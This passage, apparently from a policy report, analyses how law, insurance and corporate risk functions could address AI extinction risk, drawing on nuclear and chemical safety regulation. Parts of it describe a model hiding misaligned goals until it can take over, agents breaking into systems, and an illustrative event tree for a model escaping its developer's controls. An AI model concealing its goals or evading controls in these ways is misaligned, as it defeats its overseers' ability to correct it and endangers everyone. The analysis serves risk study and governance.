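But the low threshold doesn't cover every route to extinction. California's law counts harm from a single incident, and some researchers worry that people could lose control by handing more and more decisions to AI systems over many years. It would be hard to identify a single incident in that process. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could include military uses of AI.

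The duties also do not grow with the possible harm. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company chooses them. A court can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Even a larger fine would not deter anyone from causing an event that left no courts, but it could punish the broken promises that might lead to such an event.

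Suppose an AI developer has time to fix only one of two problems. The first has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 100 people, and the second has a 0.1% chance of causing one that kills everyone. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers both. Fixing the first problem would prevent one expected death, compared with eight million for the second. But if the developer measures catastrophic risk by the chance of an accident large enough to meet California's definition, fixing the first problem removes ten times as much of it. The law allows the developer to fix the second problem instead but doesn't require it.

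The EU code comes nearest to treating unrecoverable harm separately. It lists effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that help a company decide whether a risk is systemic. Companies that sign the code must also decide in advance what level of each systemic risk they would accept, and must not go ahead with a model if the risk exceeds that level. A company could set a much stricter limit for irreversible harm. But the code lets each company choose its own criteria and define them by what a model can do, so a company's existing thresholds may be enough to comply.

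Lawmakers can define extinction separately, as the US Congress did in a 2022 law that told federal officials to assess and plan for such dangers. Lawyers didn't need to be able to prove that an event met the definition, because officials can plan for an event that no court will ever judge.

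## Can insurance price part of the risk and so reduce the rest?

Nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction, but insurance might still make extinction less likely. Suppose a law required AI developers to buy cover for disasters that people would survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid for a month. To avoid paying claims, the insurer might inspect the developer, charge more for careless work and refuse cover until the developer fixed the worst faults. If some of those faults could also lead to extinction, fixing them would reduce that risk too, even though the policy doesn't cover it. Trout and colleagues also argue briefly that, although extinction itself is uninsurable, insuring the dangers that tend to go with it might help to keep it in check.

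For this to work, insurers have to be willing to cover AI disasters, and in 2026 most of them were moving the other way.

### Who covers AI in late 2026

Many business insurance policies predate generative AI and neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI camera system that checks products on a factory line. If someone sets it up badly, it can pass a whole run of faulty goods before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, so insurers hadn't charged for it.

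In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, the Verisk unit that writes standard policy wording in the United States, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from business policies. The broadest form excludes injuries, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one cost estimate. Under this wording, the insurer could still refuse a later claim if the estimate contributed to it.

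The same article reports that by the end of July 2026, Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in 49 states and Washington, DC, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The records are state by state, so one national insurer can appear many times. Trades Coverage found no state-approved product that would replace the lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W. R. Berkley had all filed by April.

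State regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to a news report cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The share of regulators who agreed may be quite different. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

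An insurer may use an approved exclusion but doesn't have to. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. He argued that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't exclude a frightening risk may turn the customer away altogether. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

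A few insurers do cover AI expressly. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI wording to seven kinds of policy in June 2026 and to its intellectual property cover in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Munich Re tested an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. But CSIS finds that these policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

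Trout and colleagues think coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They roughly estimate that an AI catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger. US insurers' $1.1 trillion surplus is far more than tens of billions, but it also backs every house, car and factory they insure.

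### Tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed a set of tests for whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues list eight, and CSIS counts nine. The ninth is usually whether the law allows the coverage. The right-hand column below applies the tests to an AI disaster that costs $100 billion and that humanity survives.

| Test | What the insurer needs | A $100 billion AI disaster |
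|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Doubtful, since attackers choose when to strike |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that it could survive | Fails |
| Average loss per event | A moderate and predictable size | Doubtful, with no past cases to average |
| Loss exposure | Enough events to estimate how often they happen | Fails |
| Information asymmetry | About as much knowledge of the risk as the customer has | Fails, unless the developer lets the insurer inspect |
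| Premium | A price that covers the risk and that customers will pay | Doubtful |
| Cover limits | Limits that are safe for it and still useful to customers | Doubtful |
| Public policy | Cover that society finds acceptable | Probably passes |
| Legal restrictions | Cover that the law allows | Mostly passes |

CSIS reaches a similar verdict on generative AI in general. It draws on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, and finds that generative AI fails the tests of maximum loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry and strains most of the others. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most basic failure, because an insurer can't tell a careful customer from a careless one if it can't see which models they run or whether the promised safeguards exist.

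Better information would help with most of the list, but it wouldn't shrink the worst case. Leung and colleagues also ask whether losses are independent, and AI does badly on this test. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day.

Extinction passes the insurability test of maximum possible loss, because the insurer would pay nothing, but it fails the premium test, because nobody would buy a policy that could never pay.

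### War, reactors and terrorism

Insurers were excluding war and nuclear accidents from ordinary home and business policies long before they excluded AI. Either can destroy everything in one place at once, which leaves insurers with no useful average loss on which to base a price.

Shipowners buy war cover separately, and insurers can withdraw it quickly. Insurers withdrew it for the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, and CSIS writes that the economic risk then became too high for shipowners even if they could find willing crews. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require.

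An insurance exclusion can stop a dangerous activity altogether, but only if someone requires the activity to be insured. Ports require insurance for tankers, and banks require it for the buildings they finance. A developer doesn't need to show anyone a policy before training a more powerful model. Without such a requirement, excluding AI catastrophes leaves the developer and its victims to bear the loss, and the developer still builds the model.

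Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electric utilities wouldn't invest in nuclear reactors without protection from catastrophic losses. Trout and colleagues describe the current arrangement in three layers. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and the owners of all the country's reactors together cover about the next $13 billion. The paper assigns the rest to the government, which would be $86.5 billion for a $100 billion accident, though in practice Congress would have to decide how to pay it. So far the government has made a modest profit on the scheme.

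Trout and colleagues call the post-2001 backstop for terrorism insurance a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Under the nuclear scheme, by contrast, every reactor owner would help pay for any other owner's serious accident, which gives them all a reason to watch one another.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar layered backstop for AI and phase it in. Trout and colleagues point out that a government that commits in advance can ask for something in return, such as premiums, security requirements or disclosure. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of a model's weapons capabilities, which no private inspector could produce. A state insurer of last resort could cover a $500 billion disaster, but it couldn't pay anyone after extinction.

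### How a premium could change a developer's behaviour

An earlier section described a hypothetical electric utility with $100 million of assets and a plant where an accident would cost $10 billion. Its judgment-proof owners spent nothing on safety because they could lose only the $100 million. The yearly chance of an accident was 1% ÷ (1 + x), where x was safety spending in millions of dollars.

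Now suppose the law makes the utility insure the full $10 billion, and the insurer can see how much it spends on care. A fair premium is $100 million a year with no care, $50 million if the owners spend $1 million on care, and $10 million if they spend $9 million. The owners will spend $9 million, which is also the best amount for everyone else.

If the insurer can't see how much the owners spend on care, it has to charge $100 million whatever they do. The owners then spend nothing on care, and they no longer have even their own $100 million at stake. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. But the owners won't build the plant at that premium, because it saves only $15 million a year over coal. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes the same point about AI, that crude premiums based on a company's size or sector don't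 reward care but do discourage the company from doing too much of something dangerous.

Insurers' limited capacity weakens the effect. If insurers will cover only the first $1 billion, the utility's owners have $1.1 billion at stake, including their own assets. They spend about $2.3 million on care, and the chance of an accident is 0.3% a year, three times as high as with full cover.

Real insurers have sometimes done what the fully informed insurer does here. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and they later paid for car crash tests. Trout explains why insurers would do more than their customers to reduce risk. A homeowner who builds in brick gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that doesn't catch fire. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers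 would benefit from safety research that no single developer wants to fund for its rivals' benefit. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should make good controls a condition of full cover instead of using exclusions.

Trout is answering Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who doubt that liability insurers will price AI in a way that makes developers safer. Trout concedes some of their case. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could help someone sue. That reduced the insurer's losses but left the customer's security weakness in place. CSIS also thinks the cyber insurance market grew without insurers learning to check customers' security. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers'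 systems continuously and to require measures such as multi-factor authentication.

In his 2025 article on when regulation by insurance works, Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if customers were taking too little care beforehand and the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He sees little room for improvement with small risks and faulty products, because buyers already punish companies that sell bad ones, and the most room with rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers. How much of that improvement insurers achieve depends on who buys the policy, how predictable the risk is, what kind of insurer sells it and how much competition it faces.

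For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), to cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect this to happen by itself, so he wants a legal mandate. It would ban "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because they aren't independent enough to say no to their parent.

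Trout had described liability rules to go with it in a 2024 paper based on nuclear power. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, so victims wouldn't have to prove that it was careless. They could sue only the developer, not the other firms involved. The law would cap the developer's liability well above what it could pay from its own assets and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. Trout thinks a cap much greater than about $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful and would only make them reduce their activity.

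Private insurers could supply perhaps a tenth or a fifth of that $200 billion, so the government would have to provide most of the rest. If Trout is right that care stops increasing at around that level, even a fully insured developer would take only about as much care to prevent extinction as to prevent a $200 billion accident.

Trout's nuclear evidence is encouraging. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout writes that the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude.

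The reactor owners' mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. The institute once got a utility's top two executives fired by sending the board and the federal regulator warnings that the two had ignored. Serious safety incidents at US plants have since fallen more than tenfold. But the government also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurers. Engineers also designed reactors part by part and understood how they worked, which isn't true of large AI models.

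### Bonds, near misses and paying in advance

Other proposals try to charge developers for extreme risks without relying on an ordinary insurance company.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds. A developer would set up a separate company that sells bonds and holds the money in safe assets. Investors would earn high interest, but if a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of their money would go toward paying for the damage. The interest rate would depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices.

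AI Frontiers guesses that the bonds would lose 2% of their value in an average year and that investors would want 10% to 14% in interest. Five developers each paying $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Even $500 million would cover only 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if its rate fell from 14% to 10%, which is very little for a company with Anthropic's revenue. Trout and colleagues add that someone would still have to measure the risk before investors could price it. AI Frontiers suggests the bonds could still be useful, because if investors refused to buy them at plausible prices, that would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers had assumed.

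Gabriel Weil, a law professor who contributed to Trout and colleagues' report, wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, based on the larger harm that the developer risked. Suppose an AI agent takes over a hospital's computers and does $10 million of damage before engineers stop it, and a court finds that the same failure had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. Under Weil's approach, the court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, which is the $1 trillion loss multiplied by its probability.

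This would make a developer pay for a disaster that didn't happen, while courts still exist to collect the money. But the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be constitutional, which suggests a limit of about $90 million here. If the 1-in-1,000 chance were of extinction, the average loss would be eight million lives, or $80 trillion at $10 million each. An award that size would bankrupt the developer, and so would a far smaller one unless its insurance covered punitive damages.

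Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which an AI company would pay everyone now for the chance that it will kill them. At $10 million per life, a developer with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would owe each person $10 a year, or $80 billion in all. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would owe each person $10,000 a year.

One commenter objected that a scheme that pays in advance "isn't insurance". Another objection is that some people would refuse any price. The commenter would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but not for any sum if already worth $50 million. If everyone had to agree, one rich person could block the whole industry. A government could avoid this by setting the payment itself, which would make it a tax on danger.

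The biggest obstacle to the tax is probably agreeing on a probability. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the sceptical group's estimate works out at about 1 in 62,000 a year, and the worried group's at about 1 in 340. If the catastrophe they had in mind would kill everyone, the AI industry would owe about $1.3 trillion a year on the sceptics' estimate and $235 trillion on the worried group's, which is more than the world produces in a year. Valuing lives in proportion to each country's output would cut the sceptics' figure to about $240 billion. The tax still has an advantage over the other designs, because it charges for extinction directly and works even if no smaller disaster comes first.

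### Do survivable disasters and extinction have the same causes?

AI Frontiers says that its bonds would make "worst-case, extinction-level scenarios" less likely, as well as the disasters they cover, but the only support it gives is the general incentive to be safer. This claim is more believable for some dangers than for others.

The same trick for getting past a model's safeguards can help criminals write a fraudulent email, attack a hospital or make a pathogen. An insurer that pays for hundreds of small incidents would learn which safeguards fail, and fixing them should also make the worst attacks harder. The same fault in widely used software might likewise cost $1 million or $10 billion, depending on who relies on it. Malpractice insurers have learned from small cases in this way. They pooled their claims files on anaesthesia, and doctors used them to find safer methods that reduced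 deaths.

Trout and colleagues warn that insurers will always struggle to control criminal misuse, because the criminals aren't their customers. An insurer can still make a developer monitor accounts and protect its models from theft.

A takeover by an AI system may give no such warning. If a system's goals differ from its developers' and it can predict that they would shut it down on finding out, it has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to take over. The developer's insurer would see years without a claim and might lower the premium.

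For example, suppose developer A's chatbots make mistakes that cost its insurer $50 million a year, and its systems have a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone each year. Developer B's claims are $5 million a year, but its more capable system is better at hiding its goals and has a 1-in-1,000 chance. An insurer that based premiums on claims would charge A ten times as much as B, although B's system is a hundred times as likely to kill everyone.

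Some loss of control produces small incidents, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents described in earlier sections. An insurer that had to pay for such break-ins would want developers to limit what an agent can reach, record what it does and keep a reliable way to turn it off. These controls would make a takeover harder, at least for a system that isn't much better at evading people than current ones. But they might not hold against a more capable system that was deliberately trying to defeat them, whereas the agents in those incidents were working on tasks people had set. The insurer would also have no financial reason to pay for controls stronger than its own losses justified.

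How much insurance would reduce extinction risk depends on how much of that risk comes from causes that insurers would tackle. Suppose the risk is 1% over a decade, and insurance halves the part that shares causes with insurable disasters. The total falls to 0.6% if that part is 80% of the risk, but only to 0.95% if it is 10%.

Insurance could also increase the risk by encouraging companies to build more. Trout and colleagues regard this encouragement as a benefit, and their report includes an estimate that $200 billion of US output over a decade depends on insurers doing their part. If easier cover led developers to build faster and raised every danger by a tenth, the 0.6% would become 0.66%, still well below the risk without insurance, but the 0.95% would become about 1.05%, slightly above it. On these figures, insurance reduces extinction risk only if more than about 18% of that risk shares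 causes with the disasters insurance covers, and nobody has measured that share.

### What would count as evidence

It would be easiest to check whether premiums respond to safety at all. Suppose two developers have similar revenue and products, but only one lets outside evaluators test its unreleased models. If that developer pays noticeably less for the same cover, and its premium goes up when it stops allowing the tests, insurers are pricing safety. If premiums follow revenue alone, they may slow the industry a little but won't make any developer more careful.

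So far there is little sign that insurers price safety closely. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI before covering them. But nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't be compared exactly, but Trout and colleagues take the gap as a sign that underwriters are underestimating the risk.

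Researchers could also test whether small incidents predict worse ones. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one that pilots use to report near misses. Researchers could use it to check whether models that cause more minor incidents per user also do worse in controlled tests for deception and sabotage. If they do, an insurer that charges for small incidents is also charging indirectly for more serious risks. If the models with the fewest incidents do worst in those tests, premiums based on claims would reward the wrong developers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so researchers would have to compare successive models as well as companies, and a clear answer might take years.

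Neither check would show whether insurers' controls could stop a takeover. Researchers could test that more directly by training a model to evade people, giving it the best available tools, and seeing whether the controls an insurer requires can contain it. They would have to repeat the test with each stronger generation of models, because controls that contain one generation may not contain the next.

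## What would a risk function have to change?

A company's risk function is the group, usually led by a chief risk officer, that keeps its risk register and reports to the board. Insurance can reduce extinction risk only where that risk shares causes with disasters people survive, but an AI developer's risk function could work on extinction risk directly. To do so, it would have to count harm to everyone, treat unrecoverable losses differently from other losses, and limit the chance of disaster instead of holding capital against it. Regulators of chemical plants, reactors and aircraft already do much of this.

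### Counting everyone's losses

Managers could start by adding a column to the risk register. Next to the company's own losses from an event, they would record the harm to everyone else, with deaths counted rather than converted into money. The column would change little for the retailer in an earlier section, but for an AI developer it would contain the largest number in the register.

Safety engineers plot such losses on an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. It is an insurer's exceedance curve with deaths in place of dollars. In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which treats an accident at one site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*,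 since withdrawn, instructed inspectors of chemical sites and extended that point on the graph into a line along which accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare.

Suppose a chemical plant could have a fire that kills 5 people once in 1,000 years, and a gas release that kills 200 once in 10,000 years. Accidents with at least 5 deaths have a yearly frequency of 0.11%, and the line allows 0.2%, so the plant passes there. Accidents with at least 200 deaths have a yearly frequency of 0.01%, which is twice the 0.005% the line allows, so the plant fails there.

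If the line were extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow human extinction at most once in 800 billion years. Even the sceptical forecasters' estimate cited earlier, about 1 in 62,000 a year, is 13 million times higher. No company could show that it met such a limit. HSE drew the line for chemical sites, and under the withdrawn guidance, inspectors were not to enforce it even there when it was the only ground for action.

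Limits on the risk to each person are easier to apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in the UK nuclear industry, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats this idea of tolerable risk as central to its decisions. These limits apply to extinction without extrapolation, because an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everybody gives each person a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from it.

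| Estimate from an earlier section | Average person's yearly chance of dying | Where it falls under the UK nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 95 | Unacceptable |
| Median expert, 2026, rapid AI progress | At least 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 7,000 | Unacceptable |
| Median expert, 2026, slow AI progress | At least 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 56,000 | Between the two limits |
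| Sceptical group | At most 1 in 62,000 | Between the two limits |

The 2026 panel forecast an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's people, so the table uses a tenth of the panel's probabilities. The comparison makes AI look worse in one way, because the UK limits apply to one plant and the estimates cover a whole industry. If five developers shared the risk equally, each one's share of the rapid-progress figures would be between 1 in 22,500 and 1 in 35,000. But the comparison also understates the danger, because a limit on individual risk is the same for a plant that endangers one farmhouse as for one that endangers the planet.

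A risk function needs a second loss column, for harm to outsiders, only where the harm would leave nobody to make the company pay, or where the payment would exceed everything the company owns. The main objection to this column is that courts and regulators should handle harm to outsiders, and that a manager with two columns won't know which to follow. This is right for most harms, because courts and regulators already turn them into costs in the first column, which records the company's own losses.

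### A separate class for unrecoverable loss

A risk function would need separate rules for unrecoverable losses. It would not score them on the risk matrix, let managers weigh them against the company's gains, or offer "accept" or "transfer" as responses in the risk register. Adding a column to the matrix with a higher severity score would not be enough, because managers routinely weigh bad outcomes against expected profit or pass them to an insurer.

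The class would have to be narrow, or departments would try to add the risks that concern them most. The first section's test was whether anyone would be left to pay claims or make them, and it would exclude even a pandemic as severe as COVID-19.

There is less precedent for this than for counting deaths. In 1980 a committee advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered limits on the loss of things a region can't easily replace, such as an important aquifer or rich farmland. It proposed none because nobody had worked out a sound reason for any particular number, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Arms-control treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright. Some AI developers already consider whether harm could be undone when they choose which dangers to watch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety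 Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose test for catastrophic outcomes includes that they are "instantaneous or irremediable", and OpenAI uses a similar criterion. But the quoted text doesn't set stricter rules for the dangers nobody could recover from.

Regulators disagree about whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. The 1980 committee proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 100 deaths would count as about 251. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE preferred a plain count of expected deaths, after research questioned such weights. A separate class for extinction risk lets a company act without settling this argument, since it doesn't depend on how much worse extinction would be than eight billion separate deaths.

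The main objection to treating extinction as a loss no gain can offset is that this makes the loss in effect infinite, which would forbid any activity with the slightest chance of causing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, raises this problem and suggests avoiding it with the British principle that operators must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, operators must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

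HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and reported a suggestion that an operator near the unacceptable limit should pay up to ten times the value of the benefit. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, worth £13.2 billion. At ten times that value, a developer could refuse the safeguard only if it cost more than £132 billion. ALARP therefore puts a finite limit on what the developer must spend, but the limit here is high enough to require almost any safeguard that worked.

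The rule that no gain can offset the loss makes sense only above some probability of that loss. Below it, the company should keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The rule should also apply only to the company's own gains. Jones found that people might rationally accept some chance of extinction from AI if it cured enough diseases, but the people who would bear that risk should make that choice through a government, rather than leave it to a company's finance department.

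### Limiting the probability, over the life of the activity

Solvency II already limits an insurer's yearly chance of ruin to 0.5%, and the insurer can meet that limit by raising money. A limit on extinction risk has to apply to the probability of extinction itself, so a developer that exceeds the limit must make extinction less likely or stop development.

US nuclear regulators took almost two decades to write a limit of this kind. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed that larger releases of radioactive iodine from a reactor should have to be rarer. In 1973 US regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and defined "serious" by the radiation dose. In 1976 the advisory committee proposed the same number, but its limit was much weaker because it counted only accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized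 airliner as serious.

Nobody could check a reactor against such a number until the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large use of probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, engineers break a possible disaster into steps and estimate how likely each one is. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 10 years, its two backup generators both fail one time in 100, and operators then fail to restore power in time one time in 10. The core overheats once in 10 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 years. This calculation follows one path through an event tree, which works forward from an initial failure. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. It might show that each generator fails one time in 10, so both fail one time in 100 if the failures are unrelated. But if the generators are in the same basement, one flood can stop both. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly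 all the backup generators.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the advisory committee drafted trial goals, each with an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower target to aim for. It compared reactors with coal, whose pollution it estimated killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A reactor could cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and should aim for fewer than two. The NRC adopted simpler goals in 1986. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying from cancer.

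An American's chance of dying in an accident was then about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first goal allows a reactor to add about 1 in 2 million to a neighbour's annual risk. The sceptical forecasters' estimate for AI is about 32 times that limit. The NRC's goals are a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have influenced which safety improvements the agency requires.

Reactor risk limits are set per year, which would be too short a period for AI. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit a company's business cycle but would leave out a terrorist who spends several years building a biological weapon with a model's help. A stolen model can also keep causing harm for as long as anyone has a copy. The limit should therefore cover a model's whole life, and the company should keep a running total across models. If it trains two models a year for ten years, and each has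 a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 0.2%.

The serious objection is that nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities for AI. Several groups have tried.

### What trials on AI have found

Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies choose risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a stated harm, and use them to decide where to set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds until estimates of risk improve. They didn't propose a numerical risk threshold for AI. Other industries offer little guidance on events with many deaths. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

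Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted the nuclear approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose scenarios, estimate how much harm each would do without AI, and ask experts how a given test score should change the estimate. They could then say, for example, that a model scoring above some level will probably cause more than $1 billion in damage a year. To show what numbers make possible, they cite the aviation limit. US regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight-hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

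The same group tested the method on cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). In seven of nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. Nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates for one scenario. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage they would do than about whether each step of an attack would succeed, and their disagreement grew as the AI's test tasks became harder. Estimates from language models standing in for experts were often lower and expressed with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

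In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn three companies' rules into common limits. They estimate the harm from cyberattacks, with and without AI, by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. Their inputs imply that a model able to carry out a whole network attack would add about $67 billion a year to worldwide cyber harm if anyone could use it. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of what it would be with unrestricted access. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative.

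Anterola and colleagues put more trust in a simple test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model had finished it before 2026. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so they want companies to fix the number of attempts in advance. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any limit. For AI that speeds up AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a limit on how fast AI progress may depart from its trend.

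None of these trials estimated the chance of extinction. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and three co-authors, comes closer because its severity scale runs up to global catastrophe. Assessors place each danger in a wide probability band instead of giving it a single figure. The paper argues that AI is harder to assess than a reactor partly because it adapts to new settings and people can't easily see how it works.

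*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed the state of the field. An AI risk model can cover only the scenarios somebody thought of, so its total may be only a lower bound. That is good enough for deciding which safeguard to build first, but a company needs an upper bound to show that its risk is under a limit. Most models also assume that their steps are independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at avoiding detection too.

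### One register entry, before and after

Suppose an AI developer is about to train a model more capable than any it has built. Its risk team draws an event tree for loss of control to rewrite the entry in its risk register, with a low and a high estimate for each step. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The model can outplan people at most things | 10% | 50% |
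| If so, its goals lead it to try to escape control | 2% | 10% |
| If it tries, the company's controls fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| If they fail, nobody else stops it before everyone dies | 10% | 20% |
| All four | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200 |

The high figure multiplies four pessimistic guesses, which would make it too high if the guesses were unrelated. They are probably linked, because a more capable model would be harder to contain at every step. The tree also leaves out other routes to extinction, such as an engineered pathogen, which a real entry would include.

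| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A faulty model damages the company's reputation | The model leads to the death of all people, or a collapse no institution recovers from |
| Loss | Lawsuits, fines and lost sales of over $500 million | Eight billion lives, with no dollar value |
| Probability | "Rare" | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 200 over the model's life |
| Evidence | Managers' opinions at a workshop | Capability tests, containment trials, two outside teams' estimates and a list of what nobody has tested |
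| Limit | None; the score of 5 out of 25 is within risk appetite | 1 in 10,000 over the model's life, compared with the high estimate |
| Response | Accept, and insure what insurers will cover | Reduce the chance or don't train |
| Decision-maker | Head of product | The chief risk officer can stop training; restarting takes a board vote and an outside evaluator's agreement |
| Stop condition | None | The high estimate passes the limit, the model evades a control in testing, or someone steals a copy |

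The limit is the UK ceiling on the yearly risk a nuclear plant may impose on a member of the public, but applied to the model's whole life. The high estimate is 50 times the limit, so under the new entry the company can't begin.

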